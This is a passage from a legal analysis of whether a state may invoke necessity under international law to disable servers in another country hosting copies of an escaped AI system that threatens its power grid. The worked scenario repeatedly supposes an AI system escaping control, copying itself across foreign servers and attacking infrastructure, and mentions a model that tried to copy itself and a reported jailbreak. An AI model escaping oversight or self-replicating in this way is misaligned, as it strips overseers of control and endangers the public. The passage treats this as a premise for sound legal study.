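Backups can matter more than either, because a hospital that switches to a copy in another city may lose only minutes. Whether the harm is reversible also matters, since a bank can make a late payment on the third day but nobody can undo a death. A also has to count the services that depend on the one it stops. If the hospitals' records are unavailable, pharmacies may be unable to check prescriptions, and laboratories may have nowhere to send results.

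The acting state will not know everything that runs in the building when it has to decide whether to disable the servers. Arimatsu and Schmitt would resolve any doubt about whether this would seriously impair another state's essential interests against the acting state, because it is exempting itself from the law. On their view, it cannot benefit from having failed to ask what else the building hosts.

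### Two cloud outages

On 1 March 2026, during the Iran war, drones struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. Two facilities in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

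Around 60 AWS services in the region went down (404 Media, *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). Several large banks in the Emirates, including First Abu Dhabi Bank, had outages at about the same time, but The National could not tell whether the damage to the data centers had caused them. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written five months later, attributes outages at banks, payment platforms and consumer apps across the Gulf to the attacks.

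Many customers' backups did not help. AWS divides each region into physically separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the standard recovery plans failed. Customers were responsible for keeping copies further away.

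Recovery times varied widely. The ride-hailing company Careem was fully operational again within days, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. Amazon had first estimated needing at least a day to restore power and connectivity. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that six months later Amazon gave up on restoring data held only in one of the zones in the Emirates. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy.

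The strikes wrecked buildings and equipment, so they are a better guide to option 3 than to option 2. The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 is closer to option 2 because it damaged no hardware. According to Amazon, a fault in the software that manages domain name records cut off a database service in Northern Virginia. Engineers fixed the fault in under three hours, but AWS needed about 15 hours to return to normal because so many other services relied on the database. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million reports from users in over 60 countries. Some Lloyds Bank customers in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts.

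Both outages suggest that option 2 could disrupt services for longer than A's figure of two days, which covers only the time the machines would be off. H's hospitals and T's payment system might need many more hours to restart, and some data might not come back intact. A has to include that time and risk in its assessment.

### H's hospitals

Option 1 should not affect the hospitals if it works as planned. H could still object that A had impaired its interest in governing its own territory, which is essential to any state. But if every breach of sovereignty counted as a serious impairment, necessity could never excuse such a breach, contrary to the *Caroline* letters.

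Accidental damage is a more serious worry. Suppose A's engineers estimate a 2 per cent chance that their deletion tool will corrupt the hospital records. On a reasonable assessment, that risk is easy to justify when weighed against a probable national blackout. Arimatsu and Schmitt's version of the test is stricter because it excludes the plea when essential interests are "at risk" of serious impairment, but they do not specify how large the risk must be.

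If the accident then happened, H would rely on the wording of Article 25, which concerns an act's effects and not what the acting state expected. A could lose even though its estimate had been sound. A can reduce the risk by testing the tool on rented servers of the same type and by asking the data-centre company whether the hospital records share any storage with the 40 instances.

For option 2, the result depends largely on H's backups. If the hospitals can switch to a complete copy in another city, the shutdown probably does not seriously impair any essential interest. If they have only printed lists of current patients' medicines and allergies, they could treat those patients but would have to postpone most operations, and it would be arguable whether the impairment is serious. If they have no copy at all, the impairment is serious on almost any view, and A's plea could succeed only on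 the weighing reading.

A can influence which of these situations it faces. Three days may be enough for the hospitals to export the records of their current patients, and A could offer engineers and equipment to help. It could also start the shutdown when the hospitals have the fewest operations planned. If H refused to let its hospitals prepare, A could argue that H had brought part of the harm on itself. That argument would help A if the states' interests are weighed against each other, but it is weaker on the bar reading because the hospitals would still be unable to work.

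### T's payment system

Option 1 should leave T's payments running too. Option 2 would stop them, and the Dutch government and others regard banking as an essential interest.

Two days without payments is less clearly serious than two days without hospitals, because most payments can go through later and people can use cash in the meantime. But where few people carry cash, many would be unable to buy food, fuel or medicine. The Gulf banks described their problems as intermittent, and according to The National the AWS incident mainly disrupted connections and availability, not core systems. T's position could be worse, because the core of its payment system is in H's data centre. The harm may be slight if T has a second site that can take over, but otherwise A should expect a court to find serious impairment.

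A needs an excuse towards each state whose rights it infringes, so it has to assess the harm to T separately. Good backups in H's hospitals have no bearing on that assessment. The 2001 text reflects this by referring to the "State or States" owed the obligation, where the 1980 draft used only the singular.

It is less clear whether T's loss also counts when H brings the claim. It does not under the wording of Article 25, because A owes only H the duty to respect H's territory. But the Commission referred more broadly in its commentary to the "State or States concerned", and a weighing of all other considerations would naturally include T's loss. Arimatsu and Schmitt also refer to other states in general.

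The broader view seems better, because under the narrow one T's loss might not count in any claim against A. A would not touch anything on T's territory, and stopping a server in H may not breach any obligation A owes to T. If T had no claim of its own and H could not rely on T's loss, A could stop payments throughout T without having to justify that harm to anyone.

Disabling the servers may also affect states that A has not considered. UNIDIR describes the free flow of data across borders as a defining feature of the cloud, so a single data centre can serve customers in many countries. A should ask the company which public services run in the building and in which countries people use them. The company could probably supply this information even if it refuses to name its customers.

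The two readings treat many small losses differently. If the test is only whether any one state suffers a serious impairment, A would pass it even if ten states each lost a minor service for two days. On the weighing reading, a court could add the losses together, since the Commission wrote of competing interests "whether these are individual or collective".

### The international community and the internet's shared systems

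The condition also protects interests that no single state owns. The most relevant here are the internet's shared systems, such as the domain name system and the exchange points where networks pass traffic to one another. Hickey and colleagues report that UN groups have produced norms since 2015 against state cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure serving the public. The norms are not binding, but H could cite them as evidence that states share an interest in protecting such infrastructure.

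Shutting down one ordinary data centre would rarely do this kind of harm. The root servers, for example, have copies at many sites around the world. But if H's building also housed the main exchange point for several neighbouring countries, Option 2 might cut all of them off from much of the internet, including countries to which A owed no relevant obligation.

An outage should not count as seriously impairing an essential interest of the international community just because it reaches many countries. The outage of October 2025 affected people in more than 60 countries, but most of them lost the use of some apps and websites for less than a day, and few governments would call that serious impairment. An outage that left nobody in a region able to call an ambulance for two days would come much closer.

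Arimatsu and Schmitt identify the rule of law as another common interest, which is harmed whenever a state exempts itself from its obligations. They want the acting state to consider this harm in its assessment. But the harm cannot count as a serious impairment by itself, because then no plea of necessity would ever succeed.

A's method may endanger the community more than its choice of target. If A feared that it had missed some copies, it might release a self-spreading program to find and delete them, which is close to one of the remedies in Vermeer's study. Such a program could get out of control and damage networks around the world, as NotPetya did. A would then have endangered everyone to protect itself. A does not need such a program to delete 40 known instances in one building.

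## When the acting state helped to cause the danger

Article 25(2)(b) denies the plea of necessity to a state that "has contributed to the situation of necessity", no matter how grave the peril is or how little the operation harms anyone else. In the worked case, State A had no connection with the AI system until the system gained access to A's grid. A real government might find it harder to claim that it had no connection, because the strongest AI systems come from companies in a few countries, whose governments may fund research, buy the products and decide what the companies can export.

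### Carelessness and its limits

Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, derives the condition from the principle that nobody should benefit from their own wrong. The condition also guards against moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when somebody else will suffer the consequences. If A could disable servers in H's data centre even when its own neglect had helped to cause the danger, it would have less reason to protect its grid or watch its developers.

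During the drafting of the Articles on State Responsibility, states objected that customary law did not bar a state from pleading necessity when it had contributed to the danger. Lahmann nonetheless considers this condition firmly established, because the ICJ applied it to Hungary in the Danube case.

The main objection is that nearly every crisis has some domestic cause. Sloane, whom Diamond quotes, expects that a state will almost always have contributed something. In 1980, West Germany's delegate to the United Nations gave the example of a tanker like the *Torrey Canyon* running aground because the coastal state had failed to put warning lights on a newly discovered reef. The delegate thought it unfair to forbid that state to bomb the wreck, unless it had caused the accident deliberately.

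The International Law Commission requires the contribution to be substantial, which partly answers this objection. But the Commission did not explain how to tell a substantial contribution from an incidental one, and it deliberately worded the exclusion more strictly than those for force majeure and distress. The test is also all or nothing, so a contribution just above the threshold defeats A's plea entirely, while one just below it has no effect under this condition.

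### Does the state have to be at fault?

The Commission's commentary on Article 25 does not mention fault, although some earlier drafts did. According to Lahmann, Paddeu and Waibel's *Necessity 20 Years On* would require some degree of fault, such as negligence.

The wording of the Articles suggests that a state's contribution to the danger can bar the plea even if the state was not at fault. Article 39, on compensation, takes account of an injured party's "wilful or negligent action or omission", as quoted in Aceris Law's *Contributory Negligence in Investment Arbitration* (2018). So the Commission knew how to require fault, but did not do so in Article 25. The purpose of the condition on contribution, however, supports requiring fault. A rule against benefiting from one's own wrong presupposes a wrong, and no rule can deter a government from creating a danger it could not foresee.

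Investment tribunals hearing claims from Argentina's financial crisis have disagreed about the condition that a state must not have contributed to the emergency. By Diamond's count, only two found that Argentina had met it. In *Urbaser*, the tribunal asked whether Argentina had meant its actions to bring about the emergency, or must have known that its policies would lead to one. In *LG&E*, the tribunal expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed, and found no serious evidence that it had. This reversed the usual burden of proof, which falls on the state pleading necessity.

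Other tribunals required much less to reject the plea. In *Impregilo*, Argentina lost although it had not intended or planned the crisis, partly because it had long failed to control public finances. In *National Grid*, it was enough that Argentina's policies had created "a fertile ground for the crisis to develop".

The most literal reading would be stricter still, because any causal link would defeat the plea, even if the state's contribution was small and the state was not at fault. The committee that reviewed the *Enron* award described this reading without adopting it, and the reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's threshold. The committee annulled the tribunal's finding against Argentina because the tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion that Argentina's policies were misguided, without working out what the law required. By the same reasoning, an AI expert's opinion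 that A regulated its developers badly would not prove that A contributed in the legal sense.

The dispute matters for AI because developers and governments often learn what a system can do only after its release. Suppose A licensed a model after thorough tests found nothing alarming, and the model later escaped. Under the *Urbaser* approach, A could still plead necessity. If fault is irrelevant, A might lose that plea, because the model would not have been in use without the licence.

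Requiring fault seems the better rule, but A should not rely on a court adopting it. A's safest course is to record what it knew and why it acted, since it will probably have to prove its case.

Some of those records may need to go back many years. Diamond finds no limit on how old the relevant conduct can be, and the *Enron* tribunal relied on problems that had built up over a decade. H could cite a research grant that A made long before the system existed, though A could more easily argue that such old, general support was incidental. Conduct during the emergency may also count, as it did in *National Grid*. If A's first attempt to delete the system was clumsy and the system attacked sooner in response, H could argue that A had worsened the peril on which its plea relied.

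### The state where the system was developed

Suppose a private company in A developed the system with only light supervision from A's government. The company's mistakes are not automatically A's contribution. Article 25 refers to contribution by "the State", so unless officials directed or controlled the company's work, H would have to find something that the officials themselves did or failed to do.

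A's general funding for computer science would rarely be enough of a contribution to the danger. A contract to train the system to find weaknesses in power grids would be more likely to qualify, because it would have helped create the ability that now threatens A.

Export decisions also differ in how closely they are linked to the danger. If A had allowed the sale of the chips in H's data centre, H could argue that A had approved the hardware running the copies. That link is probably incidental, because the system could have rented other servers. The link would be much closer if A had let the developer send the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) to a foreign customer with poor security, and the system had escaped from there.

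A licence to release the system would also be A's own act. How much it counted against A would depend largely on what the regulator had seen. Approval would be easier to defend after a clean test report than after a report that the model had tried to copy itself.

Failure to regulate is the hardest case. The ICJ held that Hungary had contributed "by act or omission", so inaction can count as a contribution. State A could answer that an omission matters only if the state had a duty to act, and that no general rule of international law tells states how closely to supervise AI developers. The Argentine awards weaken that answer, because tribunals treated poor economic policy as a contribution without first finding that it had breached an international obligation.

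Brigitte Stern, one of the arbitrators in *El Paso v. Argentina*, disagreed with this approach. She asked whether the United States should answer for the worldwide subprime crisis because its securities regulator had not monitored the banks closely enough. A government that failed to monitor an AI company could make a similar argument. But Stern was in the minority, and the award examined Argentina's contribution under an emergency clause in an investment treaty, not directly under Article 25.

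H's argument would be much stronger if A had breached an obligation to other states. Diamond, who writes about pandemics, argues that if a state breaches an obligation meant to prevent the emergency it now pleads, the breach is evidence of contribution. Neither the Commission nor the tribunals have directly addressed this. But if A had agreed by treaty to make developers secure their models against escape, and had never checked whether they did, it could hardly call its failure incidental.

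### What the government knew and could control

A government's power over a model also affects how a court would see its inaction. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives the example of the United States, where President Biden directed leading AI developers in 2023 to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on returning to office, then introduced a voluntary version of such reviews in June 2026.

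Days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared serious cybersecurity risks after a reported jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable, but complied by disabling the models for everyone. The government soon reversed the order. According to Chavez, the United States had never before used export controls to take a working AI model off the market.

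The order shows that a government can have the power to withdraw a private company's model at short notice. If A had once used such a power, it could not easily tell a court that the developer was beyond its control. The order concerned access to the models, not an escape, and it is not evidence that the United States contributed to any emergency.

Lifting the order could matter more than issuing it. Suppose A restored access and somebody then used the same flaw to set the system loose. H would argue that A contributed to the danger by restoring access. If A had checked that the flaw was fixed, it would have a good answer in a court that required fault, but perhaps none under the approach in *Impregilo*.

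A test that does not require fault could also reward governments for failing to examine AI models. If A's regulator reviews every model, H can cite its decisions against A, but if the regulator never asks for test results, H can cite only an omission. Requiring fault would reduce this problem, because a careful review would count in A's favour and wilful ignorance would count against it.

On that approach, light supervision would probably not defeat A's plea if A had no warning about the system. If A had read reports that the system was trying to escape and had let the developer continue, the plea should fail.

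### A state that only bought access

A would have a stronger case if it had only bought access to the system, for example to answer letters to its tax office. H could argue that A's payments helped to finance the developer. But unless A was by far the largest customer, the system would almost certainly have existed without A's payments, and A's contribution would be peripheral.

A's use of the system could weaken its plea more than the purchase would. If A's energy ministry gave the system passwords to the grid's control network, and the escaped copies now use those passwords, A directly helped to create the peril. The same would be true if the system escaped from a government project in which officials had switched off its safeguards. In either case, A would have to show that its officials had taken reasonable care, and even that might not be enough.

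### A state with a badly protected grid

In the last version, A did not develop, fund or buy the system, but left its grid poorly protected. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts thought that a "mere failure to take preventive measures" to protect a state's own networks does not bar the plea. Lahmann finds their reasons unclear and points out that the UN has long urged states to take such measures. A January 2004 General Assembly resolution listed eleven elements of protection, including emergency warning networks, exercises and contingency plans. In 2015, a UN group of government experts called on states to protect their critical infrastructure.

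The experts' norms are voluntary, but Lahmann thinks a court could still consider whether a state followed them. Lahmann would let each state choose its own measures and would make allowances for those with fewer resources. No state can achieve perfect security, but complete negligence should defeat the plea if it caused the peril. Lahmann's other reason for requiring fault is that poorer states would otherwise be in a worse legal position than rich ones.

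This limit is sensible, and it may be closer to the Tallinn view than it looks. "Mere failure" naturally describes a missed update or a delayed upgrade. It fits less well if A's grid operators had used default passwords for years and ignored repeated warnings.

Even gross neglect should count only if it made a difference. Suppose the system had a 95 per cent chance of getting into A's neglected grid and would have had a 90 per cent chance of getting into a well-protected one. A's neglect then contributed little. If basic precautions would have reduced the chance to 10 per cent, the neglect was probably the main reason the system got in. These figures are illustrative, but A could use the AI Security Institute's tests on a well-secured simulated network to support a claim that its neglect contributed little.

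H could reply that good preparation also limits the damage after a break-in. If A cannot disconnect its grid within 72 hours because it never planned how to, the lack of a plan helped turn an intrusion into a national emergency.

### The states most able to act

The state where the developer is based may have the best chance of stopping the system. It can demand the developer's records and question the engineers who know the model's weaknesses, and it may have powerful cyber forces. But its history of funding, licensing or supervising the developer gives H the most grounds to contest its plea. A state with no link to the system may have a stronger plea but be unable to reach the servers.

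In Lahmann's pipeline example, Norway's specialists lack the code to enter the server near Moscow and could not write it in time. The United States might already have the code, because its cyber forces prepare access to adversaries' systems in advance. If the attacker were an AI system developed in the United States, the United States might be better able than Norway to stop it but would have a weaker plea of necessity.

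Losing the plea can be harsh on the threatened population, most of whom had no say in how their government supervised the developer. Ago raised a similar doubt in 1980, asking whether it was fair to deny any excuse to a state in extreme danger because, for instance, its financial policy had been too lax. But the patients in H's hospitals had even less say over A's policy. Losing the plea also would not physically stop A from saving its grid, though it would make A responsible for the breach.

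The developer's home state might instead help a threatened state that did not contribute to the danger. Lahmann rejects a general "collective" plea, under which a state could respond to another state's emergency, but treats assistance as a separate matter. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. If necessity makes the threatened state's operation lawful, there is no wrongful act to assist. The home state could then supply code and information even though its own plea would have failed.

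The international lawyer Helmut Aust takes the narrower view that necessity excuses the state in danger without making its act lawful, so a state that helps must itself meet the conditions for the plea. The developer's home state might then fail to meet them because it contributed to the danger. Lahmann finds convincing arguments on both sides but thinks the text of the Articles favours allowing assistance, because a successful plea precludes the wrongfulness of the act.

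Even on that view, the home state must leave the operation to the threatened state. Supplying the system's technical records, or a tool for deleting the copies, would count as assistance. If the home state's own engineers logged in to H's servers and deleted the copies, the home state would need its own defence, and H could cite the home state's contribution to the danger against that defence.

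## Acting against a host state that has done nothing wrong

State A can lose the plea of necessity through its own conduct. Article 25 sets no condition about the host's conduct, however, so H cannot defeat the plea just by showing that it behaved well. H's conduct matters mainly when it gives A a lawful alternative.

A can take countermeasures only after H has committed a breach, because Arimatsu and Schmitt note that the law does not permit anticipatory countermeasures. The plea of necessity depends on the danger to A, so it allows A to act before the blackout, even if H has broken no rule.

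### The attraction and the objection

In Lahmann's scenario, the threatened pipeline carries gas from the Troll field in the North Sea to a plant near Bergen. If it bursts in December, Norwegians will lose gas supplies at the start of winter and a large amount of methane will escape. Norway has traced the attack to a server near Moscow but doesn't know who owns it.

To take countermeasures, Norway would have to show that Russia was behind the attack or had failed in its duty to prevent it. Norway has only hours to act, but forensic work takes time, and proving that a government directed a group of hackers is even harder. If Norway pleads necessity, it doesn't have to prove either point, and its plea could succeed even if the server belonged to a dentist whose computer somebody had hijacked. In its official position, published in 2021, Norway accepts that a state can plead necessity without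 this proof. Lahmann expects the plea to matter most to smaller states, which often cannot monitor foreign networks closely enough to identify an attacker quickly.

A needs this advantage even more than Norway does, since there may be no culprit for it to find.

But this is also the main objection to the plea. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures normally depend on the affected state having agreed, attacked or broken a rule, whereas necessity depends on A's predicament. If the AI system had rented servers in another country, that country would have faced A's operation instead of H, so H could obey every rule and still not be safe from such an operation.

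H is also subject to A's judgment, at least at first. Outsiders can check fairly objectively whether a hurricane prevented a state from performing an obligation, but Sloane points out that necessity involves a choice between competing values.

### What the host knows and can do

A blameless host state may be unaware of the danger, trying to stop it, or unable to stop it. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that states have a duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

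An unaware host has not breached that duty, which covers only what a state knows about. The leading case is *Corfu Channel*, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 for mines that had damaged British warships in its waters. Crawford later explained to the International Law Commission that, to be responsible, Albania had to be on notice of the mines but did not have to know that failing to warn of them was wrongful (*Summary record of the 2587th meeting*, 1999). A therefore cannot lawfully take countermeasures against H until H learns of the 40 servers.

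A's plea of necessity is also weak at this stage, unless A had no time to notify H or had good reason to think that calling H would make things worse.

In the worked case, H knows about the AI system and is trying to stop it through the courts. H is meeting its duty, so A still cannot take countermeasures. But A's plea of necessity may succeed even though H has done nothing wrong, because H's court order will come too late.

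If H's court unexpectedly issued its order in time and the company was ready to comply, A would have to call off its operation. If H's officials instead stopped working on the case, A could also argue that H had breached its duty. Necessity should still be A's main argument, because A could hardly prove within 72 hours that H was no longer making a reasonable effort.

Now suppose that H knows but cannot act, perhaps because rebels control the town where the data centre stands. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, a state that lacks the means to stop an operation does not breach due diligence, and it need not accept another state's offer of help. H could therefore turn away A's engineers without giving A grounds for a countermeasure. Arimatsu and Schmitt show why necessity is useful with a similar case, in which a non-state group attacks from a country whose government cannot stop it.

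The plea is strongest here, because A gains nothing by waiting. But even if H's government cannot reach the servers, it may still be able to consent to A's operation, so A has to ask. If H refuses, that helps A show that it had no other way.

A rich host with specialised police can usually keep A out by dealing with the servers in time. A poorer host without such police is more exposed to other states' emergency operations, although it has done nothing wrong.

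### Justification or excuse

Lawyers disagree about whether necessity is a justification, which would make A's operation lawful, or only an excuse, which would relieve A of responsibility for an operation that remains unlawful. Crawford illustrated the difference by comparing a killing in self-defence, which is lawful, with a killing in a fit of insanity, which is unlawful even though the killer may escape criminal responsibility.

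The Commission's view shifted during the drafting. According to Sloane, Ago wrote in 1979 that there is no breach at all when a circumstance precluding wrongfulness is present. Twenty years later Crawford found this too broad. The Danube judgment had treated Hungary's treaty as still in force, and Crawford thought a surviving obligation should still count when a court decides whether to excuse its breach. The United Kingdom had added that a state pleading necessity acts only because it has no better option, in a situation that should end as soon as possible. Crawford concluded that force majeure, distress and necessity were closer to precluding responsibility than to precluding wrongfulness.

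Even so, Crawford did not divide the six circumstances into two groups, reasoning that a clear case of necessity may be more convincing than a marginal case of self-defence. Sloane objects that this confuses a question of fact with one of principle. That seems right, because the strength of A's evidence does not change the plea's legal effect once A has proved its emergency.

Vaughan Lowe argued in 1999 that the Commission could have treated all such conduct as wrongful but excused. According to Vidmar, one of Lowe's reasons was that authorising conduct weakens the rule against it. For example, a legislature can authorise drivers of emergency vehicles to break the speed limit, or it can keep the limit for everyone and not punish those drivers. Authorising them may encourage other drivers to ignore the limit.

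Lowe's other reason is that the wider community, not just the injured state, has an interest in whether states keep their obligations. According to a summary in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Key debates*, Lowe distinguishes an injured state's right to give up its claim to reparation from a right to release another state from its duty to obey the law. On this view, A's operation would still be a breach that concerned other states, even if H never complained.

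The comparison with drivers assumes that an excuse tempts people less than a permission does. Sloane gives a reason to doubt this in discussing whether Article 25 is meant only for judges, which is that officials read the rules judges apply and adjust their conduct to them. A's lawyers would know before the operation that an excuse was available, and a government facing a blackout may not care much whether it has an excuse or a permission. To rely on the excuse, A would still have to admit that it had broken the law, which might discourage it from treating such operations as routine.

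Helmut Aust reaches a similar result by comparing the six circumstances. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures involve some conduct by the state whose rights are affected, but force majeure, distress and necessity do not. Aust adds that self-defence and countermeasures help to preserve or restore the rule of law between states, whereas necessity merely responds to outside events. He therefore sees no good reason to let any state other than the one in danger rely on necessity.

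Federica Paddeu disagrees, arguing that conduct covered by a valid plea of necessity is lawful. Paddeu notes that states pleading necessity claim to have acted lawfully, not to have acted unlawfully with an excuse. Paddeu adds that calling such conduct "non-wrongful" instead of "lawful" may express moral or political discomfort but does not change its legal character. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a government accused of a breach will nearly always choose the more flattering description.

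The wording of the Articles is better evidence for Paddeu. Article 25 concerns "precluding the wrongfulness of an act", and an act that is not wrongful is hard to call unlawful. According to Lahmann, several states wanted a formal distinction between justification and excuse, but the International Law Commission deliberately declined to make one. The commentary in places supports the opposite view, describing necessity as rarely available "to excuse" a breach. The Commission again used the phrase "justification or excuse" in later work on international organisations, so it never settled the question.

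Arguments from domestic law don't settle the question either. Arimatsu and Schmitt warn that the distinction comes from criminal law and that lawyers cannot simply transfer it to relations between states. Vidmar finds the analogy plausible because contract and tort law make the same distinction. Aust better explains why H's position seems unfair, but a court that followed the text would probably hold that a successful plea makes A's operation lawful.

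### Whether H may resist

Sloane quotes the American scholar Kent Greenawalt's standard account of the distinction between justification and excuse, under which nobody should interfere with a justified act but others may stop an excused one. If necessity is a justification, this account, taken literally, would require H's engineers to let A's deletion tool finish.

The host state can block the acting state's traffic at its own border without breaking any general obligation to that state, so it doesn't need a defence. Nothing in Article 25 requires the host state to tolerate the operation. The plea protects the acting state against a later claim but doesn't give it a right to the host state's cooperation.

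Blocking could embarrass H, though, by making its five-day timetable look like a choice. If H can cut the 40 servers off from the outside world within minutes to keep A out, it could have done the same to protect A's grid from the AI system. Blocking only A's traffic is easier to defend, because it does not show that H could have isolated the system.

Countermeasures, such as breaking into A's network to disable the tool, are riskier for H. If necessity justifies A's operation, A has committed no wrongful act, so H has no basis for countermeasures. If necessity only excuses the operation, the act is still wrongful, but the excuse removes A's responsibility, and Article 49 allows countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. A supporter of the excuse view could answer that it should be enough for the act to remain wrongful, but that conflicts with the article's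 wording.

H would also have to decide how to respond before anyone had ruled on A's plea. Its response might be a lawful countermeasure if the plea later failed, because A's operation would then have been wrongful from the start, but would probably be unlawful if the plea succeeded. H can avoid that risk by blocking the traffic.

If A chose option 2 and shutting down the data centre was about to close H's hospitals, H would also face a grave and imminent peril. H could then plead necessity for disabling A's tool inside A's network, provided that blocking the traffic would not work and that H's response did not seriously impair an essential interest of A. H would have difficulty meeting the second condition if its response caused the blackout that A feared.

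### An ally that supplies the means

Suppose A has the evidence but no tool for deleting the copies, and an ally, State B, has the tool but is in no danger itself. Whether B may hand over the tool under Article 16, the rule on helping another state to commit a wrongful act, depends on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. On the justification view, B may hand it over if A's plea is good, but on Aust's view B must not.

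Sloane uses NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, which Belgium defended before the ICJ partly on grounds of necessity, to show why the difference between justification and excuse can matter. States outside NATO could lawfully have contributed to the campaign if necessity had justified it, but not if necessity had only excused it.

States under cyberattack often need help, so it matters whether other states may lawfully give it. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that technologically advanced states assisted Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. A ban on helping would leave many weaker states with no response to a serious operation that was not an armed attack. It might also tempt them to call the operation an armed attack, because the law clearly allows collective self-defence against one. But allowing help would bring powerful states into the dispute, which could escalate it.

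Even on the justification view, B has helped with a wrongful act if A's plea fails, for instance because A contributed to the danger. B's responsibility then depends on what it knew. According to Lahmann, Article 16 requires that B actually knew the circumstances, not just that it should have known. Lahmann therefore suggests that allies might share no more information than they must. If the United States gave Norway the code to enter the Russian server without learning anything else about the situation, the United States would not be responsible if Norway's plea failed. Ignorance would not protect B if it had credible evidence of illegality and deliberately avoided finding out more.

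This advice may protect B, but it could make the operation more dangerous. B's engineers know their tool best, but if A told them nothing about the data centre, they could not warn A that the tool might damage the storage holding the hospital records. It would be safer for B to ask for A's evidence and to help only if the evidence was good. Responsibility under Article 16 would then give B a reason to check A's plea before the operation.

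B would need its own defence if it ran the tool itself, but it could instead lend A a team of engineers. Under Article 6, when one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's conduct counts as that of the receiving state if it exercises that state's governmental authority. The team would have to work under A's authority and control, not B's.

### Acting for a state in danger

If A has nobody who could run the tool, even with help, and asks B to carry out the operation, Lahmann would not allow B to plead necessity on A's behalf. Allowing this would resemble collective countermeasures, which Estonia's president supported in 2019, arguing that the world had long benefited from collective efforts to stop violators. France rejects collective countermeasures, as did most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts. Lahmann argues that Estonia's reason does not apply to necessity because there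 may be no violator to stop. Extending the plea to states in no danger would also invite abuse.

Arimatsu and Schmitt are more open to the idea. They do not decide whether necessity is a justification. If it is, they think other states should be able to assist A or act for it, but only at A's request and within the limits A sets. This would bring necessity into line with self-defence, which can be collective.

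The argument seems to be missing a step. A's plea concerns A's obligation to H. B has its own obligation to respect H's territory, and justifying A's breach does not automatically justify B's. B would have to show that Article 25 covers a state protecting an essential interest that is not its own.

Crawford's remarks in 1999 give B some support. According to the International Law Commission's record, Crawford said a state pleading necessity acts "in its own interests or in other interests of concern to it". The United Kingdom had asked about police officers who cross a border to save someone from a mob, and Crawford thought necessity should cover them even if the person in danger had no link to their state. But these were remarks in a debate, and saving one person from a mob is much less open to abuse than a general power to disable servers on behalf of friendly states. B would be safer planning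 on Lahmann's answer.

If the AI system endangered every state, B could plead necessity on its own behalf, so the wider danger would make only a limited difference. H would also be in danger, so it would have a strong reason to consent or to speed up its court proceedings. The UN Security Council might also order H to shut down the servers, so B would have to consider whether the Council could act in time.

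A collective plea would matter more if the danger were certain but nobody knew where it would strike. Suppose the system will shut down one of 50 national grids tomorrow, each equally likely. Each state faces a 2 per cent chance of a blackout, which is probably only a possible peril and so not enough for a plea of its own. A blackout somewhere is certain, yet none of the 50 could act if each had to plead its own peril.

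B's best argument would be that the commentary extends essential interests to those of the international community as a whole, and that the peril to the 50 states taken together is certain. No court has accepted this argument. It would be more convincing if the other 49 states had asked B to act, because B would then not be appointing itself to act for them. Their requests still could not waive H's rights, and B would have to meet every other condition of Article 25.

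### Who bears the cost

Even when the plea succeeds, A protects itself partly at H's expense. H may have to pay engineers to check its systems after option 1, and it could lose far more under option 2. Manton defends the plea by arguing that international law must sometimes be flexible to avoid breaking down. H could reply that this argument supports letting A act but does not explain why H should pay for it.

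The natural answer is for the acting state to compensate the host state. Crawford argued in 1999 that since nobody is at fault in a case of necessity, there is no reason to leave the loss with the state whose rights were overridden. A state that acts in its own interests should bear the cost, at least as far as that is fair. He made a similar point about distress. If a state's ship enters a foreign harbour in an emergency and pollutes it, the harbour's state should not have to bear the loss, because that would make states less willing to help ships in danger.

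The same reasoning applies to servers. If H expects A to pay, it has less reason to resist option 1 or to withhold consent. A also has a reason to choose the operation that costs H least. If A was unwilling to pay for a few days of H's engineers' time to save A's national grid, a court might doubt that the grid was essential.

The Articles leave open what A owes after a successful plea, so this reply depends on A's promises and on rules outside Article 25. It also works only for losses that money can repair. A payment can cover H's engineers and the company's lost income, but it cannot compensate a patient who died because the hospital had no records. It also cannot restore H's right to decide what happened on its territory, since A made that decision without H's consent.

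## Ending the operation, restoring service and paying compensation

Once State A has saved its grid, H will want its data centre back and will probably want money. Article 27 in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) covers both. Under it, a plea of necessity is "without prejudice to" two matters:

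- compliance with the obligation, "if and to the extent that" the necessity no longer exists;
- the question of compensation for any material loss that the act caused.

Article 27 is "without prejudice" to compliance and compensation, which means that it does not settle either question. The phrase allows for cases in which the same facts also end the obligation, as when a breach justifies ending a treaty. Otherwise the obligation "regains full force and effect" when the necessity ends. The article neither grants nor denies H compensation, so H needs another rule to support its claim.

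In *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity*, Paddeu uses an example to distinguish resuming performance from paying compensation. A state owes a neighbour 10 tonnes of rice on the first of every month, but an emergency lasts from 10 February to 15 July and the state misses five deliveries. It must resume deliveries on 1 August. Whether it must also pay for the harm caused by the missed deliveries is a separate question, because its original obligation was to deliver rice, with no option to pay instead.

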